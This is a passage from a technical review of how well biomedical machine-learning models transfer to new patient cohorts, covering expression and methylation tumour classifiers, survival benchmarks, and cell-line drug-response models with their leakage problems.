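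Both schemes test a procedure for training models. Each round produces a model with different weights, so the final model, trained on all the cohorts, still needs to be tested on a cohort that no round used.

Bernau recommends summarising the matrix by its median, because one or two odd cohorts can distort the average. A median suits a comparison between algorithms, but a hospital considering a model needs to know how bad the result might be there. The simplest answer is to list every cohort's AUC with its interval and its number of events. A prediction interval goes one step further and estimates where the AUC in the next cohort is likely to fall. *Machine Learning for Live-Birth Prediction After IVF/ICSI From Structured Clinical Data* (2026), a review from fertility medicine, calculates one by converting each AUC to its log-odds, averaging, and adding the variation between studies to the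 uncertainty of the average:

average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

Here τ² is the variance between cohorts, SE is the standard error of the average, and t comes from the t-distribution with two fewer degrees of freedom than there are cohorts.

Suppose a model has AUCs of 0.82, 0.80, 0.78, 0.75, 0.72 and 0.68 in six cohorts, each large enough that sampling error within it is negligible. On the log-odds scale, the average is 1.16, the standard deviation between cohorts (τ) is 0.28, and the standard error of the average is 0.12. This average corresponds to an AUC of 0.76, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.70 to 0.81. The 95% prediction interval for a seventh cohort is wider, at 0.58 to 0.88 (using t = 2.78). A hospital that needs an AUC of at least 0.70 therefore could not rely on this model without testing it on its own patients.

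## How models of tumour expression and methylation do on new patients

Six cohorts give only a rough idea of how a model will do in the next one. Wang and colleagues tested their pretrained in-context model, PRTS, on 13 TCGA cancers and on 174 public cohorts that they had set aside during its development. They did not retrain it for any of these cohorts.

### PRTS in known cohorts, unseen hospitals and new cohorts

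The 174 cohorts supplied 175 prediction tasks. In 113 tasks, the labelled patients and the new ones came from the same cohort. In the other 62, the new patients came from a different cohort that recorded the same outcome, such as breast cancer grade. TCGA supplied 44 more tasks. About half of the cohorts in the wider collection are cancer cohorts, so the averages outside TCGA also reflect conditions such as lupus and tuberculosis.

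Scores use the rescaled measure introduced earlier, which is 2 × AUC − 1 for two classes and 2 × C − 1 for survival, with 0 meaning chance. For more than two classes, the score is the average of 2 × AUC − 1 over the classes, and for a continuous outcome it is the correlation between predicted and actual ranks. The mean scores below weight these four kinds of task equally. If every task had two classes, a mean of 0.34 would correspond to an average AUC of 0.67.

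The table compares PRTS with penalised (ridge-type) regression and with TabPFN v3.5, the strongest of the 13 other methods in the main comparison. Some of the figures are calculated from the published differences between models.

| Where the new patients came from | Tasks | PRTS | TabPFN v3.5 | Penalised regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same cohort as the labelled patients | 113 | 0.393 | 0.375 | 0.352 |
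| A different cohort | 62 | 0.341 | 0.333 | 0.340 |
| TCGA, mostly the same hospitals as the labelled patients | 34 | 0.401 | 0.382 | 0.364 |
| TCGA, only hospitals with no labelled patients | 34 | 0.378 | 0.370 | 0.349 |

Within cohorts, PRTS had a small but statistically clear lead over both. In a new cohort the lead disappeared. PRTS, a network with 220 million parameters, ranked patients about as well as penalised regression, a linear model, with a difference of 0.001 (95% interval −0.025 to 0.026).

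In an earlier version of the study, PRTS outperformed penalised regression by 0.050 in new cohorts. That lead came from the gene-selection error described above and disappeared once Wang and colleagues corrected the error.

The averages of 0.393 and 0.341 come from different tasks, so the fall between them doesn't isolate the effect of moving to a new cohort. The true loss would be larger than 0.052 if the outcomes in the cross-cohort tasks were easier to predict, and smaller if they were harder. Measuring it would require predicting the same outcome for the same patients twice, once with labels from their own cohort and once with labels from another.

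The hospital comparison in TCGA uses the same patients and outcomes for both ways of splitting the data. A predictor that knew only the hospital had a median score of 0.111, which suggested that models score higher under random splits partly because they have already seen the hospitals. When Wang and colleagues kept each hospital's patients together, so that every new patient came from an unseen hospital, PRTS's score fell by 0.023 (95% interval 0.008 to 0.043). That equals a loss of about 0.012 in AUC, much less than the average loss of 0.069 that Howard and colleagues measured for tissue slides. At unseen hospitals, PRTS was still ahead of penalised regression but no longer clearly ahead of TabPFN. All these hospitals followed one programme's protocol, so the test shows little about the effect of a change of laboratory.

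The cross-cohort tests included changes of laboratory, and often of assay, but Wang and colleagues helped the models by standardising each gene over the new cohort's own samples. The score of 0.341 therefore applies to patients whose samples are processed in large batches, not to a patient whose sample arrives alone.

Adding 20 labelled patients from the new cohort to the input raised PRTS's score from 0.341 to 0.389. Penalised regression and TabPFN improved by about as much, so the benefit came from the labels rather than from anything specific to PRTS. Wang and colleagues also used PRTS to forecast, from a pilot of 30 patients, how accurate it would be with a full cohort. The forecasts missed by 0.180 on average, compared with 0.260 for a standard extrapolation. An error of 0.180 is still large when typical scores are between 0.3 and 0.4.

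Using several labelled cohorts instead of one also helped when the new cohort had no labels. Across 73 new cohorts and outcomes, scores were 0.035 higher with two to four reference cohorts together than with one. Penalised regression fitted to the same pooled references was again about as good. PRTS's own uncertainty partly predicted its failures, as its accuracy tended to be lower when it spread its probabilities more evenly over the possible classes (rank correlation −0.79). A hospital can calculate that spread before it has any labels.

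BulkFormer, which was pretrained by filling gaps in bulk profiles, did much worse. Linear models fitted to its embeddings averaged 0.204 over the 175 tasks, against 0.351 for penalised regression on the genes themselves and 0.340 for GeneICL. One possible reason is that 134 of the 174 cohorts used microarrays, while BulkFormer was pretrained on RNA sequencing data. On TCGA, which used sequencing, the gap was smaller (0.284 against 0.344).

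### Patients shared between public cohorts

Wang and colleagues audited their split after an outside reanalysis found patients who appeared in both the held-out and development cohorts. The overlap mattered because some of PRTS's training tasks came from the development cohorts.

They first searched the notes and sample records for any mention of an overlap. Then they compared survival times. Two cohorts that list the same long series of follow-up times probably contain the same people, even if one records the times in months and the other in years. Finally, they looked for pairs of expression profiles in different cohorts that were each other's closest match. They set how close a match had to be using 180,989 pairs of cohorts from different diseases, which should have no people in common, so that at most one such pair in 40,000 would appear linked.

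The audit linked 34 of the 174 held-out cohorts to development cohorts, directly or through another held-out cohort, and the evidence was strong for 27. Almost all of GSE17536, a colorectal cancer cohort, was also in a development cohort with a different accession number. The two shared 133 survival times, and 169 people matched by expression.

Removing every task affected by shared patients left 137 tasks. On these, PRTS led TabPFN by 0.015, compared with 0.013 on the full set, so the shared patients do not explain its lead.

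The comparison also revealed errors in the development cohort's survival data. The curated file listed patients still free of disease as relapsed and relapsed patients as disease-free, and every follow-up time was 12 times too long. No test task used that cohort, but a tester who downloads a single public dataset might have no second copy to check it against.

### Survival models moved between TCGA and ICGC

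PRTS did worst on survival. Its average score on the 39 survival tasks outside TCGA was 0.186, equivalent to a C-index of 0.59, and a random survival forest scored 0.187. Wissel, Janakarajan and colleagues (2025) found the same difficulty in models built specifically for survival. In *SurvBoard*, they compared two statistical methods and ten deep ones on 28 cancer datasets, training the models directly on the survival data without pretraining on an outside collection.

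For two cancers, the researchers trained models on data from either TCGA or the International Cancer Genome Consortium (ICGC), which includes many studies from outside the United States, and tested them on data from the other. They trained the liver cancer models on TCGA and tested them on a Japanese cohort. They trained the pancreatic cancer models on a Canadian ICGC cohort and tested them on TCGA. Each method produced 25 models from different splits of the training data, and the researchers tested all 25 on the whole outside cohort.

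No method was best in both cancers, and two pairs of cohorts are too few to choose a method by. In pancreatic cancer, BlockForest, a random forest that treats clinical and genomic variables as separate blocks, was second best at ranking patients and had one of the smallest errors in predicted survival probabilities. In liver cancer, the penalised regression PriorityLasso was among the best at ranking patients but among the worst at predicting survival probabilities. One measure of calibration was so much worse in the outside cohorts that Wissel and colleagues drew no conclusions from it.

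Training on all the TCGA cancers at once, a form of transfer learning, usually improved how well models ranked patients. The deep networks gained most and BlockForest least. This training also tended to worsen calibration. The tests used only TCGA patients, so the gains may not carry over to patients from other programmes.

The room for improvement may be small. Wissel and colleagues cite a benchmark by Herrmann and colleagues on 18 TCGA cancers, in which the best models combining several kinds of molecular data did not significantly outperform a model that used only clinical variables.

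### TCGA subtypes in outside cohorts

Models that assign a tumour to a known subtype have transferred better. In *Classification of non-TCGA cancer samples to TCGA molecular subtypes*, Ellrott, Wong and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on 8,791 TCGA tumours to recognise 106 subtypes in 26 groups of cancers. They used five approaches, including a neural network trained on all the cancers together, and released 737 finished models. None of the models was pretrained on outside data. Ellrott and colleagues considered their dataset too small for large transformer models such as Geneformer.

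The breast cancer classifiers were tested on two outside cohorts. METABRIC, a large breast cancer study, supplied 939 frozen tumours measured with microarrays instead of RNA sequencing. AURORA supplied 28 tumours preserved in formalin and paraffin, which alters expression readings. In METABRIC the predictions agreed closely with the published PAM50 subtypes, and performance in AURORA was similar. Most disagreements involved tumours that fitted their published subtype poorly. The classifier was also less confident about these tumours. For luminal A, the most common subtype, the gap between its two highest probabilities had a correlation of 0.69 with how well a tumour fitted the subtype.

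This was an easier test than predicting relapse. The PAM50 subtype is calculated from the expression of 50 genes, so a classifier only has to reproduce that calculation from much the same data. Few genes are enough for this, as accuracy levelled off at about ten genes or other features in most cancers, and one of the best breast cancer models used nine. Ellrott and colleagues also left out tumours labelled normal-like or claudin-low, two categories missing from the training data. A hospital could not exclude these tumours, because it would not know in advance which patients had them.

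The preprocessing also required a whole cohort. For each gene, Ellrott and colleagues adjusted the new readings to match TCGA's distribution. As with the PAM50 normalisation described earlier, this works only if the two cohorts have a similar mix of subtypes, as these did. Luminal A tumours made up 50% of METABRIC and 54% of TCGA, and basal-like tumours made up 13% and 18%. A classifier based on the ranking of genes within each sample did about as well as the others, though it was never the best.

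### Brain tumours and DNA methylation

Doctors already use methylation classifiers to diagnose brain tumours. Methylation patterns differ between cell types, and a tumour keeps much of the pattern of the cell it grew from. The most widely used model is the Heidelberg classifier, which Capper and colleagues built from 2,801 reference samples covering 82 tumour classes and nine classes of non-tumour tissue. It is a random forest trained on labelled samples, with no pretraining. According to the review *DNA Methylation Profiling in IDH‐Mutant Gliomas*, an expanded version has 184 subclasses and 7,495 reference profiles.

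The classifier gives each class a score, and the scores add up to 1. Its developers first recommended accepting a result only if the highest score was at least 0.9, and later suggested 0.84. *Unclassifiable CNS tumors in DNA methylation-based classification* adds that laboratories generally report "no match" if the highest score is below 0.3. The classifier can therefore leave a tumour without a diagnosis, and the share of tumours it leaves undiagnosed matters as much as its accuracy on the rest.

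That share depends on the cut-off and on how specific the diagnosis has to be. *Enhancing the accuracy of molecular classification of pediatric CNS tumors* describes results for 75 children with brain tumours:

| Cut-off | Matched a broad family | Matched a specific subclass | No subclass assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 59 (79%) | 44 (59%) | 31 (41%) |
| 0.84 | 63 (84%) | 51 (68%) | 24 (32%) |

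These figures count matches, and a match can still be wrong.

The classifier's errors are hard to count because pathologists now use methylation to help settle the diagnosis. In *Outcome-associated factors in a molecularly defined cohort of central neurocytoma*, researchers ran the classifier on 136 tumours, nearly all of which pathologists had identified as central neurocytoma, a rare brain tumour. The classifier agreed in 125 cases (92%), assigned six tumours to other classes and scored five below the cut-off. The researchers treated the six disagreements as misdiagnoses by pathologists and excluded those tumours, but a test of the classifier might have counted them as classifier errors. The cohort also included cases from Capper and colleagues' original work, so the test was not fully external. In other studies, adding methylation changed the diagnosis in 9.8% to 25.0% of cases.

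Classifier updates complicate comparisons over time. A new version may split an old class in two, so the same tumour can get a different result. *DNA methylation profiling improves routine diagnosis of paediatric central nervous system tumours* ran 240 samples from children through version 11b4 and then version 12.5. It kept the 0.84 cut-off for both, although nobody had fully investigated the best cut-off for the newer version. Reports of validation results should therefore state the classifier version used.

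### One methylation classifier for several assays

The original Heidelberg model takes array data as input. Nanopore sequencing can read methylation faster, but at the low depth laboratories use for a quick diagnosis, it covers a different random subset of sites in each patient. Yuan, Jugas and colleagues (2025), in *crossNN is an explainable framework for cross-platform DNA methylation-based classification of tumors*, designed a model for such incomplete data and trained it from scratch on the same 2,801 Heidelberg samples.

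The method is simple:

1. They set each site to 1 if more than 60% of its DNA copies were methylated and to −1 otherwise. This removed small differences in scale between assays.
2. They discarded uninformative sites, which left 366,263.
3. During training, they repeatedly hid a random 99.75% of the sites by setting them to 0, so the network saw only about 900 at a time and could not come to depend on any particular one.
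4. The network has no hidden layers. It gives every site one weight for each tumour class and adds them up.

For a new patient, any site that the assay did not measure is also set to 0, so it adds nothing to the total.

Yuan and colleagues then tested the model on 2,090 outside samples from seven assays. The table shows whether the model identified the right family of tumour classes, since confusion within a family rarely affects treatment. The share of samples below the cut-off can be calculated from the published precision and sensitivity.

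| Assay | Samples | Correct, all samples | Below the cut-off | Correct, samples above the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450K array (used in training) | 610 | 97.9% | 7% | 99.6% |
| EPIC array | 554 | 94.8% | 10% | 99.0% |
| EPICv2 array | 133 | 97.0% | 11% | 100% |
| Nanopore, older chemistry (R9) | 415 | 96.4% | 8% | 99.0% |
| Nanopore, newer chemistry (R10) | 129 | 92.2% | 12% | 96.5% |
| Targeted sequencing | 124 | 89.5% | 11% | 99.1% |
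| Whole-genome bisulfite sequencing | 125 | 93.6% | 14% | 99.1% |
| All | 2,090 | 95.6% | 9% | 99.1% |

In cross-validation on the training data, the model identified the right family for 99.1% of samples, about 3.5 percentage points more than outside that data. Accuracy for the exact class fell further, from 96% to 91%. The assays were tested on different patients, so lower accuracy for one of them may partly reflect harder cases.

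The cut-offs raised accuracy from 95.6% to 99.1% but left 190 tumours unclassified. Yuan and colleagues chose them, 0.4 for arrays and 0.2 for sequencing, using these same outside samples. This may have inflated the result, though probably only slightly, because they fitted just two rounded numbers to 2,090 samples.

Sturgeon, a deeper network trained on the same reference samples, did not do better than crossNN overall. It identified the right family for 93.5% of samples. It was slightly ahead of crossNN on the two newer arrays but well behind on whole-genome bisulfite sequencing, at 80.8%. With its stricter published cut-off, Sturgeon gave a correct answer for 76% of all samples, compared with 90% for crossNN.

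A smaller study of nanopore sequencing gave similar results. In *Rapid DNA methylation-based classification of pediatric brain tumors from ultrasonic aspirate specimens*, a neural network trained on the Heidelberg samples agreed with the array result for 17 of 19 samples from children. It correctly classified all 15 samples that passed the cut-off.

Scores from different classifiers are not interchangeable. *Diagnostic evaluation of long-read nanopore sequencing for pediatric CNS tumors* lists the thresholds for several nanopore classifiers. A score of 0.75 is above the cut-off for Rapid-CNS² but inconclusive for Sturgeon.

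Yuan and colleagues also trained a version of crossNN that distinguishes more than 170 types of tumour from all parts of the body. It could help doctors who find a metastasis and do not know where the cancer began. Its precision on outside samples was 97.8%, counting only the tumours above the cut-off. Adding a tumour type means training the model again and resetting the cut-offs. *DNA methylation profiling enables subclassification of mucinous ovarian carcinoma* added 20 mucinous ovarian cancers and 17 normal ovary samples to the reference set, then used 5,379 independent cases to choose new cut-offs. The new cut-off for arrays was 0.6, compared with 0.4 for the brain tumour model.

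### Why tissue identity transfers better than prognosis

PRTS can be used to compare different kinds of outcome with the same model and similar data. Its classification tasks include diagnosis, tumour grade and response to treatment, so they do not test tissue identity alone. The scores are again derived from published differences.

| Kind of task | Same cohort | New cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.54 (75 tasks) | 0.47 (31 tasks) |
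| Survival | 0.22 (23 tasks) | 0.14 (16 tasks) |

The survival scores correspond to C-indices of 0.61 and 0.57. Survival was hard to predict even for patients from the same cohort, so the move to a new cohort explains only part of the weak performance. PRTS's predicted survival curves had an error only 8% smaller than giving every patient the same curve would have produced, and 7% smaller in TCGA.

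One reason for the gap is the number of measurements that carry the signal. Suppose that each of 900 sites is methylated in 60% of tumours of type A and 40% of tumours of type B, independently of the others, and that a rule classifies a tumour as type A if more than half its sites are methylated. A type A tumour has 540 methylated sites on average, with a standard deviation of about 15, so it almost never has fewer than 450. If a new laboratory misreads 10% of the sites at random, the average drops to 522, but the rule still misclassifies fewer than one tumour in a million. With only nine such sites, the rule would classify 73% of tumours correctly before the misreading and 69% after.

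Methylation sites are correlated and batch effects are not random, so classifiers have less redundancy than they would if sites were independent and batch effects random. But tissues differ at so many sites that crossNN can work with a small random sample of them. Among patients with the same cancer, the differences between those who will live for two years and those who will live for five are much weaker, and a modest batch effect can hide them.

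Prognosis also depends on events after the biopsy. Wissel and colleagues show that survival differed between glioblastoma patients in TCGA who had radiotherapy and those who did not. This could be because radiotherapy works, or because doctors withhold it from patients who are close to death. Either way, a model trained at one hospital learns how long patients live under that hospital's treatment decisions, and different treatment elsewhere causes concept shift. Tumour type, by contrast, does not depend on later treatment. Overall survival, the outcome in *SurvBoard*, also includes deaths from causes other than the cancer, which a tumour's genes may do little to predict.

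Subtype labels also differ from survival times. Researchers defined many molecular subtypes by grouping tumours with similar measurements, so those measurements contain the information needed to recover the label. Ellrott and colleagues found that when expression was not the best basis for a classifier, the best one was generally the type of data that had defined the subtypes. By contrast, a tumour's expression profile may not contain enough information to predict when the patient will die.

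Diagnostic models do not always transfer well, however. The blood platelet test described earlier had an AUC of about 0.55 at a new centre. Platelets carry at most a faint trace of a tumour elsewhere in the body, so the test, like a prognostic model, relied on a weak signal. Even with a strong signal, a classifier cannot identify a tumour type missing from its reference set, and it may do poorly on types that nobody has tested. Yuan and colleagues' outside samples covered 67 of the 82 tumour classes, so the high overall accuracy is not evidence of how well the classifier does on the other 15.

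## How drug-response models trained on cell lines do on patients

A drug-response model predicts how well a drug will work from a tumour's molecular profile and, often, the drug's chemical structure. Developers train these models mainly on cell lines because few patients have both a molecular profile and a recorded response to treatment. The CTRPv2 cell-line screen alone has about 400,000 dose-response curves, according to *Critical evaluation of drug response prediction models with DrEval* (Bernett, Iversen and colleagues, 2026), although other researchers keep fewer after filtering. By comparison, the patient data in *Sample-Efficient Adaptation of Drug-Response Models to Patient Tumors* (Jimenez Cortes, Lalanda and Vega, 2026) covered 714 patients from TCGA and 2,485 patient-drug pairs.

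All those curves come from only 886 cell lines and 545 compounds, so a model that must predict a new patient's drug response has at most 886 different cancers to learn from.

A good deal changes between the dish and the patient:

- A dish has no immune system, blood vessels or connective tissue. A drug that works by activating immune cells has nothing to activate.
- Researchers expose cells to a known concentration. In a patient, the body absorbs, distributes and breaks down the drug, so the tumour may receive much less.
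- The laboratory measures how many cells survive. Doctors measure tumours on scans and record a complete response, a partial response, stable disease or progression.
- Patients often take several drugs at once. The 714 TCGA patients had an average of 3.5 recorded drugs each, so a response listed under one drug may be due to another.
- A drug that kills every cell in a dish may be just as toxic to healthy tissue, which the screen does not measure.

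The molecular profiles of cell lines and patients differ too. Jimenez Cortes and colleagues reduced the profiles to two principal components and measured the distance between the centres of the datasets, allowing for the spread within each. The combined CTRP and GDSC cell lines were 0.6 from the CCLE cell lines and 18.8 from the TCGA patients. Part of that gap may be artificial, because the TCGA data had no mutation measurements and the preprocessing filled in missing values with zeros.

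### From one cell-line screen to another

Transfer between two cell-line screens avoids most of these changes, so a model that fails at it is unlikely to succeed on patients. *Benchmarking community drug response prediction models* (Partin, Vasanthakumari and colleagues, 2025), part of the IMPROVE project, tested this transfer among the five screens described earlier. It compared five deep networks and LGBM, a tree ensemble. The models predicted the area under the dose-response curve, scaled from 0 to 1.

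They trained each model on one screen at a time and tested it on all five, which gives the same kind of matrix that Bernau and colleagues built for breast cancer cohorts. The entry g(s, t), for source s and target t, is the average R² over ten splits of the data. An R² of 0 is no better than predicting the target's average response for everything, and a negative value is worse than that. A second matrix divides each entry by the model's score within its own source:

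g_n(s, t) = g(s, t) / g(s, s)

UNO, a deep network that uses gene expression and drug descriptors, had an R² of 0.841 within CTRPv2 and 0.631 when trained on CTRPv2 and tested on CCLE. Dividing the second R² by the first gives a normalised score of 0.75. GraphDRP, which represents each drug as a graph of atoms, fell from 0.855 to 0.598, a normalised score of 0.70. These were among the better results. Models trained on gCSI or CCLE mostly scored near or below zero on other screens. HiDRA had an R² of 0.722 within GDSCv1, but its normalised score on the other four screens averaged 0.088, or an average R² of about 0.06.

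The normalised score can mislead when read alone. The network tCNNS scored fairly high largely because it performed poorly even within screens, where its R² averaged 0.632, compared with 0.785 for UNO and 0.765 for LGBM. None of the six models was best everywhere, and Partin and colleagues tuned them only lightly, so small differences between them mean little.

CTRPv2 was the best screen to train on, which Partin and colleagues attribute to its size and variety. The drug counts support this. CCLE tested 24 drugs and CTRPv2 tested 494, so a model trained on CCLE and tested on CTRPv2 has to predict responses to at least 470 drugs that were not in its training data. The model's failure may have little to do with the change of laboratory.

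In other ways, the tests were too easy to show how a model would do on a new patient, whose tumour would not be in its training data. Within each screen, Partin and colleagues split the pairs at random, so the drug and cell line in a test pair had usually both appeared in training pairs. The screens also share many cell lines, and the benchmark took every line's molecular profile from the same database. UNO's 0.631 on CCLE therefore partly reflects its accuracy on cell lines that were in its training data with identical profiles.

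### Disagreement between the screens

Some of the loss comes from the drug tests. GDSCv1 counted surviving cells with a fluorescent dye, Syto60, while most of the other screens used CellTiter-Glo, which measures the energy-carrying molecule ATP. *Revisiting inconsistency in large pharmacogenomic studies* (2017) compared GDSC with CCLE and found that their molecular profiles agreed significantly better than their drug responses. Even with methods suited to each drug, it found new biomarkers that held in both screens for only about half of the shared drugs.

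Heo (2026), in *Training distribution determines the ceiling of drug-blind cancer sensitivity prediction*, measured this disagreement using nine drugs tested in both GDSCv1 and GDSCv2. The correlation between the two sets of responses averaged 0.754 and ranged from 0.57 to 0.93. Heo treats 0.754 as the ceiling for any model, which is probably too low. If the two screens are equally noisy, a model that predicted every cell line's true sensitivity would correlate with either screen at √0.754, or about 0.87. Noise on this scale limits how well a model can score but cannot explain scores near zero.

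Bernett and colleagues separated the causes more directly. They trained models on CTRPv2, refitted the dose-response curves of every screen with the same software, and tested the models on cell lines left out of training. For CTRPv1 and CCLE, the molecular data came from the same source as the training data, so only the drug tests differed, but accuracy still fell considerably. For the two GDSC screens, the expression data came from microarrays instead of RNA sequencing, and accuracy fell further. Tree ensembles were the most accurate models across screens. Bernett and colleagues suggest that averaging many trees may cancel noise specific to one study, or that simpler models overfit less to batch effects.

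### Why a pooled correlation flatters a model

Papers on drug response often report a single correlation over all pairs of drug and cell line, which mostly reflects differences between drugs. A common measure of response is the IC50, the concentration that reduces cell survival by half, and researchers usually analyse its natural logarithm. In GDSCv2, the drugs' average log IC50 spans 15.5 units, a five-million-fold range of concentrations. Responses to a single drug have a standard deviation of only about 1.5 units. A model can therefore look accurate if it predicts only each drug's average response.

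Heo shows this by splitting the correlation in two. Write the response of cell line c to drug d as the drug's average plus a remainder, and do the same for the prediction:

y = ȳ_d + e,  ŷ = m_d + ê

For each drug the remainders add up to zero, so they are uncorrelated with the drug averages, and the covariance has just two parts:

Cov(y, ŷ) = Cov(ȳ_d, m_d) + Cov(e, ê)

Dividing by the standard deviations of y and ŷ gives

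r_pooled = w_b × r_between + w_w × r_within

where r_between measures how well the model ranks drugs by potency and r_within how well it ranks cell lines given the same drug. The weights are

w_b = SD(ȳ_d) × SD(m_d) / [SD(y) × SD(ŷ)],  w_w = SD(e) × SD(ê) / [SD(y) × SD(ŷ)].

A predictor that gives every cell line the drug's average response has ê = 0 and r_between = 1, so its pooled correlation is SD(ȳ_d) / SD(y). On GDSCv2 that is 0.837, which means that about 70% of the variance lies between drugs. This predictor cannot tell which patients would benefit from any drug. Codicè, Pancotti and colleagues (2025) had already criticised the usual evaluations on these grounds in *The specification game*, and Heo cites a correlation of 0.85 from their work for the same kind of predictor.

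The pooled correlation also rises little when a model gets much better at ranking cell lines within each drug. Suppose 70% of the variance is between drugs and predictions are scaled to minimise error. A model that predicts only each drug's average has a pooled correlation of 0.84. If it also ranks cell lines within each drug with a correlation of 0.5, a large improvement, the pooled correlation rises only to 0.88.

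A per-drug correlation, calculated for one drug at a time and then averaged, removes differences in potency between drugs. It can still mislead if the model has seen the cell lines before, because some lines die under almost any drug. Heo predicted the response to new drugs from each cell line's average sensitivity to other drugs, and the per-drug correlation was 0.645. Ridge regression on the cell lines' profiles, with no information about the drug, also reached 0.645. Adding the drug's chemical structure raised this to 0.646, and so did adding 2,048 random numbers. A hospital doesn't know a new patient's average sensitivity, because nobody has tested the tumour against dozens of other drugs.

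### Accuracy once the averages are removed

Bernett and colleagues built DrEval, a public benchmark, to deal with both problems. On CTRPv2, drug averages alone explained 67.5% of the variance in log IC50, and drug and cell-line averages together explained 73.6%. DrEval subtracts the averages a model could have memorised from both the predictions and the measurements, then calculates R² on what is left.

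The most complex network tested, DIPK, had a pooled correlation of 0.91 when drug and cell line pairs were split at random, but its per-drug correlation was 0.56. Its correlation was 0.89 when ranking drugs for one cell line at a time. This doesn't show that it can choose the best drug for a patient, because doctors give different drugs at very different doses, so IC50 values are not comparable between drugs. A drug that kills cells at a tenth of the concentration is no better if patients can tolerate only a hundredth of the dose.

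What a developer should leave out of training depends on how people will use the model. *Ensemble transfer learning for the prediction of anti-cancer drug response* (2020) names three main uses, and each corresponds to a test in DrEval:

| Use | Left out of training | Share of the remaining variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an existing drug for a new patient | Cell lines | Under 20% for every model |
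| Trying an existing drug in another cancer | Tissues | Under 8% for every model |
| Developing a new drug | Drugs | About zero |

For new cell lines, a tuned random forest did best, explaining 19% of the variance that drug averages leave unexplained, and DIPK explained 11%. Drug averages account for about two-thirds of the total variance, so the forest's 19% is roughly 6% of the total. About half the models did not significantly beat a prediction from averages alone.

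Testing the models on a new tissue barely changed their ordinary scores, because those scores mostly reflect each drug's average response. With the averages removed, moving to a new tissue lowered the random forest's correlation from 0.43 to 0.29. The models had evidently relied partly on tissue type to predict response. Heo's data suggest the same. Among more than 31,000 measurements of expression and mutation, *EGFR* ranked 29,348th in its correlation with response to afatinib, a drug designed to block EGFR. Markers of tissue type ranked much higher.

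Tran and Klau, in *Drug response prediction*, concluded from baseline tests that the models learn little or nothing from the molecular data. In the post *Overcoming limitations in current measures of drug response*, researchers report that their changes to the genomic inputs had minimal impact and that the models mostly repeated each drug's average response. However, when Bernett and colleagues shuffled gene expression between cell lines and retrained the models, accuracy on new cell lines dropped noticeably, so expression does carry some signal. Shuffling the mutation, methylation and copy-number data made little difference.

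Heo argues that training on a mixture of drugs obscures the signals that matter for targeted drugs. Across 7 drugs that block EGFR, a model trained on all kinds of drugs had a per-drug correlation of 0.425, while one trained only on the other EGFR drugs reached 0.799. For 11 drugs that act on the related ERK MAPK pathway, the correlation rose from 0.427 to 0.723. These are large gains, and training on drugs with a shared target is easy to try. But only the drug was new in these tests. The training data already included the same cell lines' responses to other EGFR drugs, and a doctor would not have that information about a new patient.

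DrEval also includes two datasets closer to patients. One tested drugs on fresh leukaemia cells from patients, and the other on breast tumours first grown in mice (xenografts). Models trained on CTRPv2 lost even more accuracy on these than on other cell-line screens, though some beat the averages on the xenografts. Both datasets measure how cells respond outside the patient, so neither shows whether a patient's tumour shrank.

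The research group BIONETS drew a sweeping conclusion from this work. In *Paper published in Nature Communications*, it noted that over 100 papers on such models had appeared in 2025 and wrote, "we found none that actually works". DrEval's results are less decisive. It included three published models alongside its own baselines, and Bernett and colleagues acknowledge that their limited search over settings may have reduced the deep networks' performance. They did not test transfer learning from cell lines to patients.

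### Leakage in published methods

Leakage explains some of the gap between published accuracy and these results. In a 2026 audit, Asiaee, Strauch and colleagues confirmed leakage in 23 of 32 drug-response methods (72%). Other papers had cited those 23 more than 3,000 times. *Tissue-aware elastic net decomposition reveals shared and lineage-specific drug response biomarkers* (Strauch, Azinfar and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same team, lists the errors, which include choosing genes by their correlation with response before cross-validation, using test data to decide when to stop training, and claiming accuracy on new drugs or cell lines after randomly splitting drug and cell-line pairs.

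Heo measured how much one score was inflated, which the audit's count does not show. The score was for PASO, a deep model whose developers reported a correlation of 0.745 for new drugs. The public code kept whichever checkpoint scored best on the test data. When Heo repeated the work with a separate validation set, the average correlation was about 0.51. Choosing the checkpoint on test data added 0.042 to that average, and reporting the best of the ten test folds instead of their mean added another 0.20, so most of the inflation came from selective reporting. Choosing the checkpoint on test data raised the per-drug correlation by only 0.004, because it mainly affected how well the model predicted each drug's potency.

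Heo found the same use of test data in the code of two other well-known models, DrugCell and DeepCDR. DeepCDR is one of the six models in the IMPROVE benchmark, but Partin and colleagues retrained it with a separate validation set, so this error does not affect their figures for it.

Modest improvements are still possible without data leakage. Strauch and colleagues fitted an elastic net in which some weights apply to all tissues and others to only one, and they repeated every step of gene selection within each training fold. Across 265 drugs, this model's error was on average 5% lower than an ordinary elastic net's, and it did better for 92.5% of the drugs. TG-LASSO, an earlier method that also used tissue, had an error 13.8% higher than the ordinary elastic net's in the same evaluation.

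In one of Strauch and colleagues' tests on missing tissues, data from other tissues could not make up for the lack of skin data. Many melanomas depend on a mutated *BRAF* gene, and drugs against BRAF and the related protein MEK work well in skin cell lines. When the researchers left all skin lines out of training and predicted their response to these drugs, the shared weights did worse than the ordinary elastic net in 10 of 11 cases, with a median error 19% higher.

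### Aligning cell lines with tumours

A model can also train on patients' molecular profiles, even when nobody recorded how those patients responded. The review *Computational estimation of quality and clinical relevance of cancer cell lines* (2022) describes early work in which Geeleher and colleagues used batch correction to bring cell lines and tumours onto a common scale. Later methods, including TRANSACT, AITL, CODE-AE, TCRP and scDEAL (2020–2022), connect the two kinds of data in different ways.

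| Method | Connection between cell lines and the target | Labelled target samples in training |
|---|---|---|
| TRANSACT | Pairs the main patterns of expression in cell lines with similar patterns in tumours | None |
| AITL | Trains features that a second network cannot trace to cell lines or patients, and learns the two kinds of outcome separately | Yes |
| CODE-AE | Splits each profile into a part that cell lines and tumours share and a part specific to one of them, then predicts from the shared part | None |
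| TCRP | Practises on many small prediction problems from different tissues, so that it can adapt quickly to a new one | A few |
| scDEAL | Aligns bulk profiles of cell lines with profiles of single cells | None |

TRANSACT is the easiest to follow step by step:

1. It takes expression profiles from cell lines and from tumours, restricted to the genes that both datasets measured.
2. It finds the main patterns of variation in each dataset separately, using a form of principal component analysis that can capture curved relationships as well as straight ones.
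3. It pairs each cell-line pattern with the tumour pattern most like it, and discards pairs that are too different.
4. For each remaining pair, it looks for an intermediate pattern on which cell lines and tumours have similar distributions of scores.
5. It fits an elastic net that predicts drug response from the cell lines' scores on these intermediate patterns, then applies it to the tumours' scores.

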